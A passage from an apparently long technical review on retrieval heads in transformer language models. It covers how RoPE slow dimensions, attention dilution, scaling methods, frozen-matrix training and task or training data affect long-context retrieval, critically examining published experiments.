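The gap is widest at 32 dimensions, where the model fails most tests when the slowest dimensions are zeroed but passes nearly all of them when random ones are. Bayram ran the remaining controls with 16 dimensions. Zeroing the 16 fastest had no effect, nor did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads of the same layers. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.9%, so the model had not broken down overall. These controls are less informative than they would have been at 32 dimensions, because accuracy was still 0.885 when the 16 slowest dimensions were zeroed in the retrieval heads.

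In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions reduced accuracy to 0.31 but also raised perplexity by 10%, so the slow dimensions in that model evidently matter for more than retrieval. Doubling the text length to 8,192 tokens increased the loss of accuracy from 72 to 78 percentage points in a single run. Bayram found a loss in all five models he tested, though its size depended heavily on how many retrieval heads he changed and how he detected them.

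### Why slow dimensions suit a head formed at 4K

Bayram suggests that the slow dimensions matter because they encode long-range position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, propose instead that slow pairs can compare content because distance hardly affects them. In Gemma 7B, the queries and keys were longest in the slow pairs, so those pairs had the most potential influence on the scores. Heads that attended to a fixed position, such as the previous token, relied mostly on the fastest pairs.

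The angles in OLMo-2 fit the content explanation better. The model has a RoPE base of 500,000, so its 16 slowest pairs each turn by at most 0.22 radians, or about 12 degrees, over 4,096 tokens. A pair that turns so little provides limited information about position within that range, but it can register a match in content at nearly full strength whether the needle is ten tokens away or 4,000.

A head that forms at 4K and relies on these pairs has therefore learned a comparison that barely depends on distance, so context extension only has to keep the pairs from turning too far. In OLMo-2, 12 of the 16 slowest pairs would turn by less than a quarter circle at 65,536 tokens with the base unchanged. Llama 2 has a smaller base, which leaves only nine pairs under a quarter circle at 4,096 tokens and none at 80,000. Its retrieval heads probably depend more on context extension to limit the turning,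 but Bayram didn't include Llama 2 in the zeroing experiments.

Barbero and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a larger base helps. They think it mainly keeps the slow pairs aligned for longer. The usual explanation had been that RoPE makes attention fade with distance and a larger base slows the fading, but they show that RoPE doesn't have to cause fading. For random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance, and for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at that distance.

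No base does this indefinitely. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't concentrate its attention on a chosen token by content in a long enough text. They suggest not rotating the slowest pairs. Small models in which a quarter of the pairs didn't rotate had slightly lower perplexity than models with ordinary RoPE (4.44 against 4.46 on one dataset). All of these models used 8,000-token contexts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change helps on much longer texts.

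### Dilution

Even if the needle's score stays exactly the same, its share of the attention falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the needle has a score of *z* and each of *n* other tokens has a score of 0. The softmax gives the needle a weight of

*e*^*z* / (*e*^*z* + *n*)

If *n* is 4,096, the needle receives half the attention when *e*^*z* is also 4,096. With 65,536 other tokens and the same score, its weight is

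4,096 / (4,096 + 65,536) ≈ 0.06.

To win back half the attention, the needle's score would have to rise by ln 16, or about 2.8.

The needle now makes up only 6% of the head's output, but its weight is still the largest, at 4,096 times that of any other token. As long as the model keeps producing the right answer, the retrieval score may therefore stay the same even though the head's contribution has shrunk to about an eighth of what it was.

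*Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) describes dilution in terms of entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread. The entropy of *n* equally weighted tokens is ln *n*, so longer texts allow attention to spread further. Multiplying all scores by a number greater than 1 widens the gaps between them, which counteracts the spread.

In the example, the needle's score has to rise from ln 4,096 to ln 65,536, which means multiplying it by 4/3. The right factor thus grows with the logarithm of the text length. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* uses a rule of this kind to test its 4K models and count their retrieval heads:

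factor = log(4,000 + *p*) / log 4,000

where *p* is the position of the query. At position 65,536, the factor is 1.34 and the needle in the example receives 52% of the attention.

YaRN includes a stronger version, which multiplies both the query and the key by 1 + 0.1 ln *s*. This multiplies the score by the square of that number, as *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) explains. For a 16-fold extension, the squared factor is about 1.63, which would give the needle 92% of the attention. YaRN's rule is an empirical fit to Llama models, where the competing tokens' scores vary instead of all being equal as in this example.

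Scaling multiplies all of a query's scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their order. If a misleading passage scores higher than the needle, scaling gives that passage even more attention. Longer texts usually contain more such passages, so a head may still fail on them after developers have fixed both the rotation and the dilution.

### Different heads need different adjustments

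The standard repairs apply the same rotation speeds and scaling to every head. Wang and colleagues argue that this is a poor compromise, because heads have different functions. To compare them, they use an "effective length", which measures how many tokens a head attends to in practice. One version of it is

effective length = 1 / (sum of the squared attention weights)

The effective length is 1 if a single token gets all the attention and *n* if *n* tokens share it equally. In the dilution example, it rises from about 4 to about 288. A retrieval head needs strong scaling to keep its effective length low however long the text is. Strong scaling would hinder a head that gathers general information from the whole text, because its effective length needs to grow. In Llama 3 8B, one head in the first layer had an effective length of a few hundred tokens that grew with the text, while a head near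 the end of the model stayed at one or two.

AdaRoPE lets each head learn its own scaling, including how quickly the scaling increases with text length. Each head also learns its own rotation speeds, except that heads sharing keys and values must share speeds. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, which natively handles 8,000 tokens. They started from YaRN's rotation speeds for 64,000 tokens and trained only the speeds and scaling on 100 excerpts from books. The table shows average scores out of 100 on RULER.

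| Version of Llama 3 8B | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4 | – | – | – |
| YaRN, no training | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| AdaRoPE, other weights frozen | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |

AdaRoPE did far better at 64K and almost fully preserved the score at 8K, which YaRN had lowered. Most of its learned changes were in the slow pairs, the part of the rotation that retrieval heads depend on.

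The comparison with YaRN can't show how much of the gain comes from treating heads separately, because AdaRoPE also learned its settings while YaRN used a fixed formula. A more direct test used a smaller model, SmolLM2 1.7B, which scored 15.8 at 64K with separate speeds for each head and 10.7 when all heads shared the same learned speeds. But SmolLM2 retrieved poorly at that length with every method, so this is weak evidence about capable models. Wang and colleagues also didn't identify retrieval heads in either model, so their account of what such heads need comes from theory and simplified examples.

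### Does retrieval survive without any training?

With YaRN, Llama 3 8B still scored 66.8 at 32K, four times its native length, on a benchmark made up mostly of needle tests. None of its weights had changed, so much of its retrieval ability can extend to longer distances without retraining. Its performance collapsed at 64K, which shows that a fixed formula can fail even at the length it was set for. AdaRoPE recovered much of the lost performance with the same attention matrices, so those matrices can't have been the main reason for the failure.

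The nine 0.6-billion-parameter models that Tokui and colleagues pretrained on 4,096 tokens nearly isolate dilution. Their full-attention layers use a RoPE base of just 100, so even the slowest pair completes a full turn about every 544 tokens. Longer texts can still produce new combinations of angles, but each pair has already passed through all its own angles many times during pretraining.

Tokui and colleagues tested these models on RULER at lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens, with and without scaled attention. Scaling raised the average score of all nine models by between 3 and 13 points. The mean rose from 18.9 to 29.1 for models with 128-dimensional heads, from 17.8 to 29.6 for those with 256 dimensions, and from 23.5 to 31.5 for those with 512. Scaling didn't change any weights, so the models must already have had some long-distance ability that dilution was suppressing. The scores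 remained low, and full training on long sequences added another 2 to 10 points.

These experiments show that a model can retrieve over longer distances without new attention matrices, but they don't show that the same heads do the retrieving. Changing the rotation affects every head, and a head that contributed little to retrieval at 4K might attend to the needle more reliably under the new settings. Computing the original retrieval score for the heads of Llama 3 8B at 8K, and again at 32K with YaRN, would show whether the same heads still rank highest when only the position encoding and scaling change.

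## What does long-context training change if the heads already exist?

Long-context training strengthens the existing heads, at least at first. In two models tracked during this training, the scores of the existing retrieval heads rose and more heads passed the threshold. But one of these models kept improving at harder retrieval tasks long after the scores had levelled off, and other models gained part of their long-context ability while their attention matrices were frozen. Existing heads can explain why simple retrieval works on long texts after so little training, but not all of the improvement.

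### Rising scores and an early ceiling

Liang and colleagues argue in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* that long-context training mainly amplifies heads that already retrieve. They followed Hunyuan-A13B through 200 billion tokens of training and found that its top heads stayed mostly the same. The number of heads scoring above 0.1 rose, and so did the average score of the heads that were above 0.1 at the start. The test inputs already contained the correct answer, so the scores can't have risen just because the model answered correctly more often.

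The ordinary needle test didn't capture most of this progress because the model's accuracy was already close to its ceiling after 20 billion tokens. Liang and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity on the answer. They gave the model the text, the question and the correct answer, and calculated the probability it assigned to each token of that answer. Perplexity kept falling until about 150 billion tokens.

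The two measures can differ because a correct answer only requires the right token to be the most probable. The model passes the test whether it gives "sandwich" a probability of 0.6 or 0.95, but perplexity on that token is 1.67 in the first case and 1.05 in the second.

Some of the gain in confidence came from better resistance to irrelevant text. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues added text before the needle while keeping the distance between the needle and the question constant. Before long-context training, the extra text made the model less confident in the answer, but afterwards it made little difference. Competition for attention from the extra text is a more likely cause of the original drop in confidence than unfamiliar RoPE angles between the question and the needle. RoPE depends only on the distance between two tokens, which didn't change, so those angles can't have caused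 the drop.

Simple retrieval also peaked early in Qwen2.5-7B. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports tests of the model during training that extended its context from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Retrieval accuracy on 32K-token texts was highest after about 4,000 training steps, then declined slightly and levelled off.

### Do head scores predict performance on other tasks?

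Liang and colleagues suggest using retrieval heads to monitor training, because scoring them takes much less compute than running full evaluations. To test the idea, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on 440,000 examples and tested it on three benchmarks with texts of 32K to 64K tokens: the question-answering part of RULER, MRCR (which uses long conversations) and LongBio (which uses invented biographies). The table shows how closely four measurements taken before fine-tuning correlated with the benchmark results.

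| Measurement | RULER questions | MRCR | LongBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of retrieval heads | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Average retrieval score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Needle test accuracy | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity on the answer | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.63 |

Perplexity has negative correlations because lower values are better.

These correlations come from six checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were independent, a correlation of 0.90 from six points would be compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 0.99. None of the LongBio correlations is statistically significant.

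The checkpoints also come from a single training run, in which almost any two measures that improve over time will correlate. For example, needle test accuracy stopped changing after 50 billion tokens, yet it correlates with later performance about as well as the number of retrieval heads does. The correlations therefore provide little evidence that stronger heads caused the better results.

### Retrieval keeps improving after the scores level off

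In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that head scores and performance don't always change together. They pretrained a 1.22-billion-parameter model on about 370 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then raised the RoPE base and trained it on up to 99 billion more tokens in sequences of 32,768.

Qiao and colleagues measured long-context training in tokens per parameter, excluding the parameters that convert between tokens and vectors. For this model, one token per parameter is about 0.82 billion tokens. After 5 tokens per parameter, they used 2,400 single-needle questions from LongBio to identify ten retrieval heads, and tracked their average score from then on.

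The average rose quickly and then levelled off after about 30 tokens per parameter, or 25 billion tokens. The number of retrieval heads rose from 10 to 13 or 14. Yet the model's RULER score on 32K texts kept rising, with some fluctuations, until training ended at 120 tokens per parameter. Most of the gain came from three types of retrieval task.

| RULER task, 32K texts | Score at 5 tokens per parameter | Score at 120 |
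|---|---|---|
| Find one needle among similar ones | 51.2 | 71.2 |
| Find several needles at once | 18.8 | 45.0 |
| Find every value listed for the same key | 10.2 | 28.8 |

Together, these gains add about 5 points to RULER's 13-task average. Some of the improvement happened while the head scores were still rising, but multi-needle tasks kept improving afterwards. The simplest single-needle tasks started at or near their ceiling, and the hardest version of the first task stayed near zero.

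The later gains also carried over to longer texts. Qiao and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in the 32K training and trained each on the same 2.1 billion tokens of 128K sequences. The checkpoint taken at 10 tokens per parameter then scored 8 on finding one needle among similar ones in 128K texts, while the one taken at 120 tokens per parameter scored 25.

The heads themselves might still have improved in ways that the retrieval score doesn't measure. Qiao and colleagues computed the scores from tests with one needle, which don't show whether a head can pick the right needle out of several. The score also doesn't reflect how much attention the needle gets, as long as it gets the most. It may also miss the heads that Zhang and colleagues looked for, which find text by its meaning.

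General progress in predicting text could also explain the later gains. Qiao and colleagues compared two groups of tokens in government reports. One group was easy to predict with the full text but much harder with only the nearest 4,096 tokens, and the other group needed no distant text. Perplexity fell for both, but in relative terms it fell about 3.4 times as fast for the first group early in the training and 2.2 times as fast at the end. The model therefore got better at predicting text in general and also kept improving specifically at using distant text.

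The study provides less evidence about whether retrieval heads form during short-context pretraining, because Qiao and colleagues picked the ten heads only after 4.1 billion tokens of training on 32K sequences. This is almost as much as the 5-billion-token extension of Llama 2 7B. Some of the ten heads may have started retrieving during that training. To find out, the researchers would have to score the heads in the 4K checkpoint on texts that fit within its context.

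### Training with frozen attention matrices

The most direct way to test whether long-context training works by changing the attention heads is to freeze their matrices. Tokui and colleagues did this in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, using the nine 0.6-billion-parameter models they had pretrained on 4K sequences. They extended each model to 262,144 tokens twice from the same checkpoint, once training all parameters and once freezing the query, key, value and output matrices in every attention layer.

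Training could still change 83.4% of the parameters, including the feed-forward networks and the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model). The table compares average RULER scores over lengths from 4K to 256K. Head width is the number of dimensions in each query and key.

| Head width | 4K model | Gain from scaling attention | Further gain from training with frozen matrices | Further gain from training everything | Final score |
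|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.9 | 10.2 | −0.01 | 2.19 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3.97 | 1.85 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 23.5 | 8.0 | 7.35 | 2.32 | 41.2 |

Scaling changes no weights, so the scaled 4K models are the baseline for measuring what training adds. Compared with them, the models trained with their attention matrices frozen showed no average gain at a width of 128 but gained more than 7 points at a width of 512. Training the attention matrices as well added only about 2 more points at each width.

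Tokui and colleagues conclude that the advantage of wide heads comes mostly from how other parts of the model adapt. Even the last 2 points may not depend on anything special about attention, since training everything also means adjusting more parameters.

### Why frozen matrices don't mean fixed attention

A frozen head can still learn to attend to different tokens, because its matrices are only one part of the calculation. Leaving out the position encoding and the normalisation of queries and keys, the score that a head gives to position *n* when it computes its output at position *m* is

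score = (*W*_Q *x*_m) · (*W*_K *x*_n) / √*d*

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are the query and key matrices, *x*_m and *x*_n are the vectors at the two positions, and *d* is the head width. Freezing fixes the two matrices. The vectors can still change, because they come from the token embeddings and the layers below.

Suppose a head's key matrix responds to one feature of a vector, such as whether the token belongs to a passphrase. If an earlier feed-forward network learns to make that feature twice as strong, the feature contributes twice as much to the score, and the needle gets more attention even though the head does the same calculation as before.

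In these models, training could also adjust the strength of the scores directly. Each head normalises its queries and keys and multiplies them by learned factors, which Tokui and colleagues deliberately left free to change. Raising all of a head's query factors by 20% would raise all its scores by 20%, much like the scaling used on the 4K models.

In the frozen models, attention weights on texts of 32K and 64K tokens were more concentrated than in the unscaled 4K models, and the ranking of the most-attended tokens changed. Both changes were larger when the attention matrices were also trained.

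In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme case. They trained small transformers from scratch with query and key matrices frozen at their random starting values. When asked to find a given token's partner among up to 30 pairs, these models reached 97% accuracy, compared with 100% for an ordinary transformer. Models whose attention weights were themselves fixed, and so the same for every input, reached only 11%.

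A head can therefore start retrieving even if its query and key matrices are never trained, because the rest of the model can learn to use them. Dong and colleagues did train the value matrices, and their sequences were very short, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work in a large model on long texts.

### Most of the added heads appear with frozen matrices too

The same thing happened during the context extension of Tokui and colleagues' models. When all parameters were trained, the nine models had 65 retrieval heads in total after the extension, 14 of which hadn't passed the threshold before. When the matrices were frozen, the models had 62, and 60 of these were among the 65.

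At least 10 of the 14 added heads also appeared in the frozen version, based on the counts for each model. In the first model with 128-dimensional heads, for example, the number of retrieval heads rose from 3 to 9 when everything could train, and 8 of those 9 also appeared with frozen matrices. At most 3 of the 8 were original heads, so at least 5 of the 6 added heads appeared in both versions.

Most of the added heads must therefore already have had matrices suitable for retrieval at the end of short-context pretraining. They passed the threshold once their inputs or the strength of their scores changed. This supports a somewhat stronger claim than persistence, namely that even heads that seem new after context extension may have largely formed on short sequences.

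The experiment measured how much the models gained from training the attention matrices when everything else could adapt too. It doesn't show how much training these matrices alone would have helped, so they may still be important in long-context training.

The results also varied a lot between training runs. At a width of 128, the three runs changed by −5.1, 7.1 and −2.0 points, an average of −0.01. At a width of 512, the gains ranged from 1.6 to 11.0 points. With three runs per width, the evidence that frozen training can help is stronger than the evidence that it helps more when heads are wider.

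### How much can persistent heads explain?

Persistent heads can explain most of the early success on single-needle tests. The models already had heads that could find and copy the needle, and a modest amount of training, or sometimes scaling alone, made these heads work over longer distances. In Tokui and colleagues' models, scaling alone accounts for 82% of the total gain with 128-dimensional heads, 67% with 256 dimensions and 45% with 512. These shares are rough estimates of what the 4K models could already do, and they include contributions from heads that don't count as retrieval heads.

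The number of retrieval heads explains much less about how well a model performs. At each of the three widths, the run with the best RULER score after full training had the fewest retrieval heads or tied for the fewest. The best model overall scored 47.3 with 4 retrieval heads, while the worst scored 25.5 with 9. Nine models are too few to conclude that more retrieval heads are harmful, but these results give no sign that models with more of them retrieve better.

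Two kinds of improvement need another explanation. The two wider designs gained about 4 and 7 points from training with frozen matrices, so those gains must have come from changes outside the matrices. Qiao and colleagues' model also kept improving on multi-needle tasks after its head scores had levelled off. Clearer inputs to the heads could account for both, for example if the vectors of similar needles became easier to tell apart, but nobody has yet shown that this happens.

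The heads could be necessary for these later gains even if they didn't cause them. To check, one could mask the same ten heads in Qiao and colleagues' model at 30 and at 120 tokens per parameter, then test it on texts with several similar needles. If the model failed almost completely at both points, the later gains would still depend on the ten heads, and would have to come from changes in what those heads receive, how precisely they select, or how later layers use their output. If the model could still find many of the needles at 120 but not at 30, other heads would have taken over some of the retrieval.

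## Does the answer depend on the task and the training data?

The answer depends on both to some extent. Different tasks use partly different retrieval heads, and so do copies of one model extended on different data. But most of these heads seem to come from a common pool, so a list of retrieval heads can change even if the model hasn't formed any new ones.

### Extending one model with different data

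*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, by Xinyu Zhao, Fangcong Yin and Greg Durrett at the University of Texas at Austin, compares copies of the same model after training on different long texts. They extended Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by raising the RoPE base and fine-tuning only the attention layers. Each copy learned one of three tasks from 400 to 1,400 examples:

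- MDQA: answer a question from the one relevant paragraph among many distractors.
- MuSiQue: answer a question by combining three facts from different places in the text.
- SummHay Citation: name the two documents, out of ten, that support a given statement.

For each task, Zhao and colleagues trained one copy on real examples and five on synthetic ones. The synthetic sets differed in how natural the needles and the surrounding text were. The most artificial set, which they call symbolic, replaced language with lists or dictionaries of four-character codes. The table gives Llama 3's F1 scores on real test questions. A perfect score is 1.

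| Task | Before fine-tuning | Worst synthetic data | Best synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| MuSiQue | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| SummHay Citation | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Making the synthetic data more natural didn't always help. On MDQA, the model fine-tuned on the most natural synthetic set did worse than the other fine-tuned models and worse than it had before fine-tuning.

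Zhao and colleagues then looked for heads that copied the answer, counting every head with a score above zero rather than above 0.1. On MuSiQue, the Llama copy trained on real data had 129 such heads, and the synthetic copies had between 67 and 112. In each synthetic copy, 76% to 87% of those heads were also on the real-data list. The best synthetic copy shared about 85 of its 112 heads with the real-data copy, while two random lists of these lengths would share about 14.

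To take the strength of each head into account, they also calculated the cosine similarity of the scores:

similarity = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the scores of head *i* in the two copies. The result is 1 if the scores are proportional and 0 if no head scores in both. Copies trained on real and synthetic versions of the same task had similarities above 0.66, except for the symbolic versions of MuSiQue and SummHay. Copies trained on real data for different tasks varied more.

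| Tasks compared | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MDQA and MuSiQue | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MuSiQue and SummHay | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MDQA and SummHay | 0.44 | 0.74 |

SummHay also involves two steps, finding the supporting text and copying the document's number. The heads that attended to the supporting text were mostly in the middle layers and had almost no overlap with those that copied the number (similarities of 0.08 and 0.07). So even within one task, which heads count as retrieval heads can depend on the step a researcher measures.

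### The right heads are necessary but not sufficient

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model needs the right retrieval heads to do well, but that having them isn't enough. In support of the first claim, they found that masking the top heads did more damage than masking random ones. They also found that copies with more of the real-data copy's heads tended to score higher.

The reported correlations include the real-data copy, which has 100% of its own heads by definition and usually the best score. The last column of the table gives Spearman's coefficient for Llama 3, recalculated without that copy.

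| Task | Copies compared | Reported correlation | Without the real-data copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA | 9 | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 0.75 | about 0.6 |
| SummHay Citation | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The link between a copy's score and the share of heads it has in common with the real-data copy is strong for SummHay, moderate for MuSiQue and absent for MDQA. For MDQA, a copy trained only on real "who" questions had 63% of the real-data copy's heads and an F1 score of 0.65, while a copy trained on natural needles in repetitive filler text had 73% of the heads but an F1 score of only 0.41.

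To find out what such copies lacked, Zhao and colleagues ran the same text through the real-data copy and a weaker copy. While the weaker copy processed the input, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from the real-data copy. The weaker copy then generated the answer without further replacements. They tested heads on both copies' lists, an equal number only on the real-data copy's list, and random heads. The table shows some of the F1 scores for Llama 3.

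| Training data of the weaker copy | No replacement | Shared heads | Heads only in the real-data copy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA, symbolic | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| SummHay, symbolic | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MuSiQue, symbolic | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MuSiQue, coded names in varied text | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Replacing the shared heads' outputs worked best in 11 of 17 comparisons and tied for best in one. In the first row, the weaker copy already used these heads, but they evidently passed on less useful information. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on synthetic data changes what earlier layers send to the heads, so the heads work on synthetic text but not on real text. This fits the experiments with frozen attention matrices, in which retrieval changed even though the heads' own matrices didn't.

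Fine-tuning all parts of the model, instead of only the attention layers, gave a less clear result. The shared heads were best in six settings, and the heads found only in the real-data copy were best in seven. Developers normally train all parts during context extension, so it's uncertain whether the shared heads explain the difference in that case.

### What different training data mean for persistence

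These results are compatible with persistence, because different datasets may strengthen different heads from the same pool. Suppose a base model has 100 heads that can retrieve, and each of two datasets strengthens 60 of them. The two extended models could share as few as 20 strengthened heads, even though neither relies on a new head. Zhao and colleagues similarly suspect that pretraining happens to prepare certain heads, which fine-tuning then adapts to the task.

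The study can't confirm this because it doesn't compare the extended copies' heads with those of the original model. Zhao and colleagues also tested each copy on its own kind of data, so the lists could differ because of the test rather than the training. Scoring the original model and all the copies on the same texts would show whether the training changes the lists.

The earlier evidence for persistence may still apply only to certain kinds of training data. The extensions of Llama 2 7B and of the nine 0.6-billion-parameter models both used data close to the original pretraining mixture, which is unlikely to shift retrieval to different heads. Extension on a narrow set of synthetic tasks might change the list of retrieval heads more.

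### The active heads change from token to token

A retrieval score averages over many tokens and tests, so a stable list of retrieval heads can hide a lot of variation between individual steps. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying rule separately to each generated token in five models. The "magic word" in their needle was a long random identifier.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied each token, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least one. The Jaccard index for the active heads at neighbouring tokens was 0.28, so if 13 heads were active at each token, about 6 would be the same.

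The Jaccard index between the active heads and a fixed list fell from 0.35 for the top 20 heads to 0.12 for the top 100. Lin and colleagues conclude from this that even a long list misses most of the active heads, but the index has to fall when the list gets much longer than the number of active heads. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, it can't exceed 0.13 even if the list contains them all.

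The figures point to the opposite conclusion. The active heads and the list together always include at least 100 heads, so the average number of shared heads must be at least

100 × 0.1236 ≈ 12.4

out of an average of 12.97 active heads. The fixed list of 100 thus contained at least 95% of the heads active at a typical token. The same calculation gives at least 89% for Qwen3 8B and about 99% for the other three models. Different members of the pool are active at different tokens, but the pool itself is largely fixed.

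Lin and colleagues found that masking the heads active at each token did far more damage than masking the same number of top heads from a fixed list. This is unsurprising, because they chose the active heads after seeing which ones had just copied the token. When they masked active heads in Llama 3.1 8B, some previously idle heads from the top 20 took over, but not well enough to preserve accuracy, which fell from 100% to zero with 20 heads masked at each step.

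They also tested whether a fixed list of heads is worse in practice than heads chosen at each step. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they used five heads to select the passages that the model could see while answering. Either a small network predicted the best five heads for each step, or they used the same five throughout. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Heads chosen at each step | Fixed retrieval heads | Fixed random heads |
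|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.376 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.358 | 0.343 | 0.280 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.384 | 0.379 | 0.375 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.111 |

The fixed list scored about 0.05 lower than choosing heads at each step in one model, 0.04 higher in another, and within 0.02 in the rest. Choosing heads at each step therefore helps at most modestly here, and a list averaged over many tokens is still a reasonable way to compare checkpoints. A list from only a few tokens would be less reliable because it could change with the words in the needle.

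### Masking heads found on other tasks

If tasks draw on a common pool of heads, masking the heads found on one task should also lower accuracy on the others. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML workshop, 2026), using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and eight tasks that involved extracting facts from the annual reports US companies file with the securities regulator. For each task, they ranked heads by the query-focused score, masked the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

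Masking the heads hurt performance on a wide range of tasks in each model. Restoring the masked heads' original outputs recovered much or nearly all of the lost probability of the correct answer, while restoring other heads, including ones in the same layers, did not. The heads therefore carried information about the answer, even on tasks that researchers hadn't used to find them.

Masking heads hurt some tasks more than others, and the vulnerable tasks were partly the same across models. The models were much less similar in which task's heads did the most damage when masked. After adjusting for the number of masked heads, results from one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. Anand and colleagues conclude that different models extract the same facts with different sets of heads.

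All eight tasks involve similar documents and short factual answers, so we would expect some transfer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, found transfer between less similar tasks. They hid a six-digit number in videos, either as speech or as text on the screen, and identified 14 heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that ranked in the top 20 for both. Masking these heads lowered accuracy on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, by 22 percentage points more than masking random heads in the same layers.

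A pool of heads shared across tasks makes it easier to say that retrieval persists, because two lists of heads can differ and still contain heads that several tasks need. It also makes masking harder to interpret, because a collapse in performance may mean the model has lost a general ability to use its input rather than a specific ability to find needles.

### Concentrated and distributed retrieval

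Models differ in how many retrieval heads they have and how evenly retrieval scores are spread across them. While developing RetMask, a training method based on masking retrieval heads, Ma and Okazaki found that retrieval scores were concentrated in fewer heads in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen3 8B or Olmo-3 7B.

RetMask generates two answers to each of about 294,000 chat requests, one from the normal model and one with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the model to prefer the normal model's answer. Ma and Okazaki masked 40 heads in Llama, using the threshold of 0.1. For Qwen3 and Olmo-3, they lowered the threshold to 0.05, and so masked 79 heads in Qwen3. The table shows the gains in points on HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks such as summarising and citing sources.

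| Model | 8K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.11 | 1.50 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 1.35 | 0.89 |
| Olmo-3 7B Instruct | 1.78 | 0.59 | – |
| Olmo-3 7B Think | 0.16 | 0.47 | – |

Olmo-3 can handle at most 64K tokens. Ma and Okazaki have since corrected an error in the Olmo experiments, and the method then worked on both versions.

They argue that RetMask works better when retrieval is concentrated, because masking the top heads then weakens the answers more and gives a clearer contrast, whereas the remaining heads can compensate when retrieval is distributed. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from four models with one training run each, and the ranking depends on text length. At 64K, Qwen3 gained almost as much as Llama and more than twice as much as Olmo-3 Instruct.

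Part of the gain also did not depend on masking retrieval heads. At 128K, contrasting a model's normal answers with its answers when non-retrieval heads were masked improved Llama by 0.79 points and Qwen3 by 0.75. So only about 0.14 points of Qwen3's 0.89-point gain depended on masking retrieval heads in particular.

The experiment also supports the idea that training on short text can improve heads that help on long text. In Llama's training data, requests averaged 64 tokens and answers 495. Yet the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the others, and the model improved at 128K. But Llama 3.1 already had a long context, so this doesn't show that training on short text can replace context extension.

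Persistence is harder to define for a model with distributed retrieval. Suppose 100 heads have scores spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15. About 40 of them are within 0.02 of the usual threshold, so small changes in score could move many heads on or off the list of retrieval heads without much effect on the model. If ten heads score 0.5 and all others are near zero, changes of this size would leave the list intact.

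In a distributed model, one way to test whether retrieval heads persist is to find the smallest group of heads that accounts for half of the total retrieval score before extension, then measure the same group's share afterwards. Checking whether the same heads are still on the list is the wrong test for such a model. Li and colleagues use the size of such a group to measure concentration. In their six models for text and images, it contained 4.4% to 10.2% of all heads, depending on the model and task. A masking test could use the same group, although masking larger groups is more likely to disrupt other abilities. When Ma and Okazaki masked more than 60 of Llama's top heads, its score on maths problems fell below 0.1 out of 1.

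### Retrieval heads for images and sound

Li and colleagues call multimodal retrieval heads, which find evidence in text or images, "intrinsic" to the base model. But when they compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B, and the two Gemma3-12B versions with each other, they looked only at heads that retrieve text. They could have included image retrieval in the Gemma comparison, because both versions accept images.

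The heads that retrieve text are only partly the same as those that retrieve images. The top 5% of heads for the two tasks overlapped by 51% on average, far more than the 5% expected by chance. When the needle was text displayed as an image, the overlap with ordinary text retrieval rose to 79%. The top image heads also changed more with context length. Only 60% of them were the same at 8K and 128K, compared with 71% for text.

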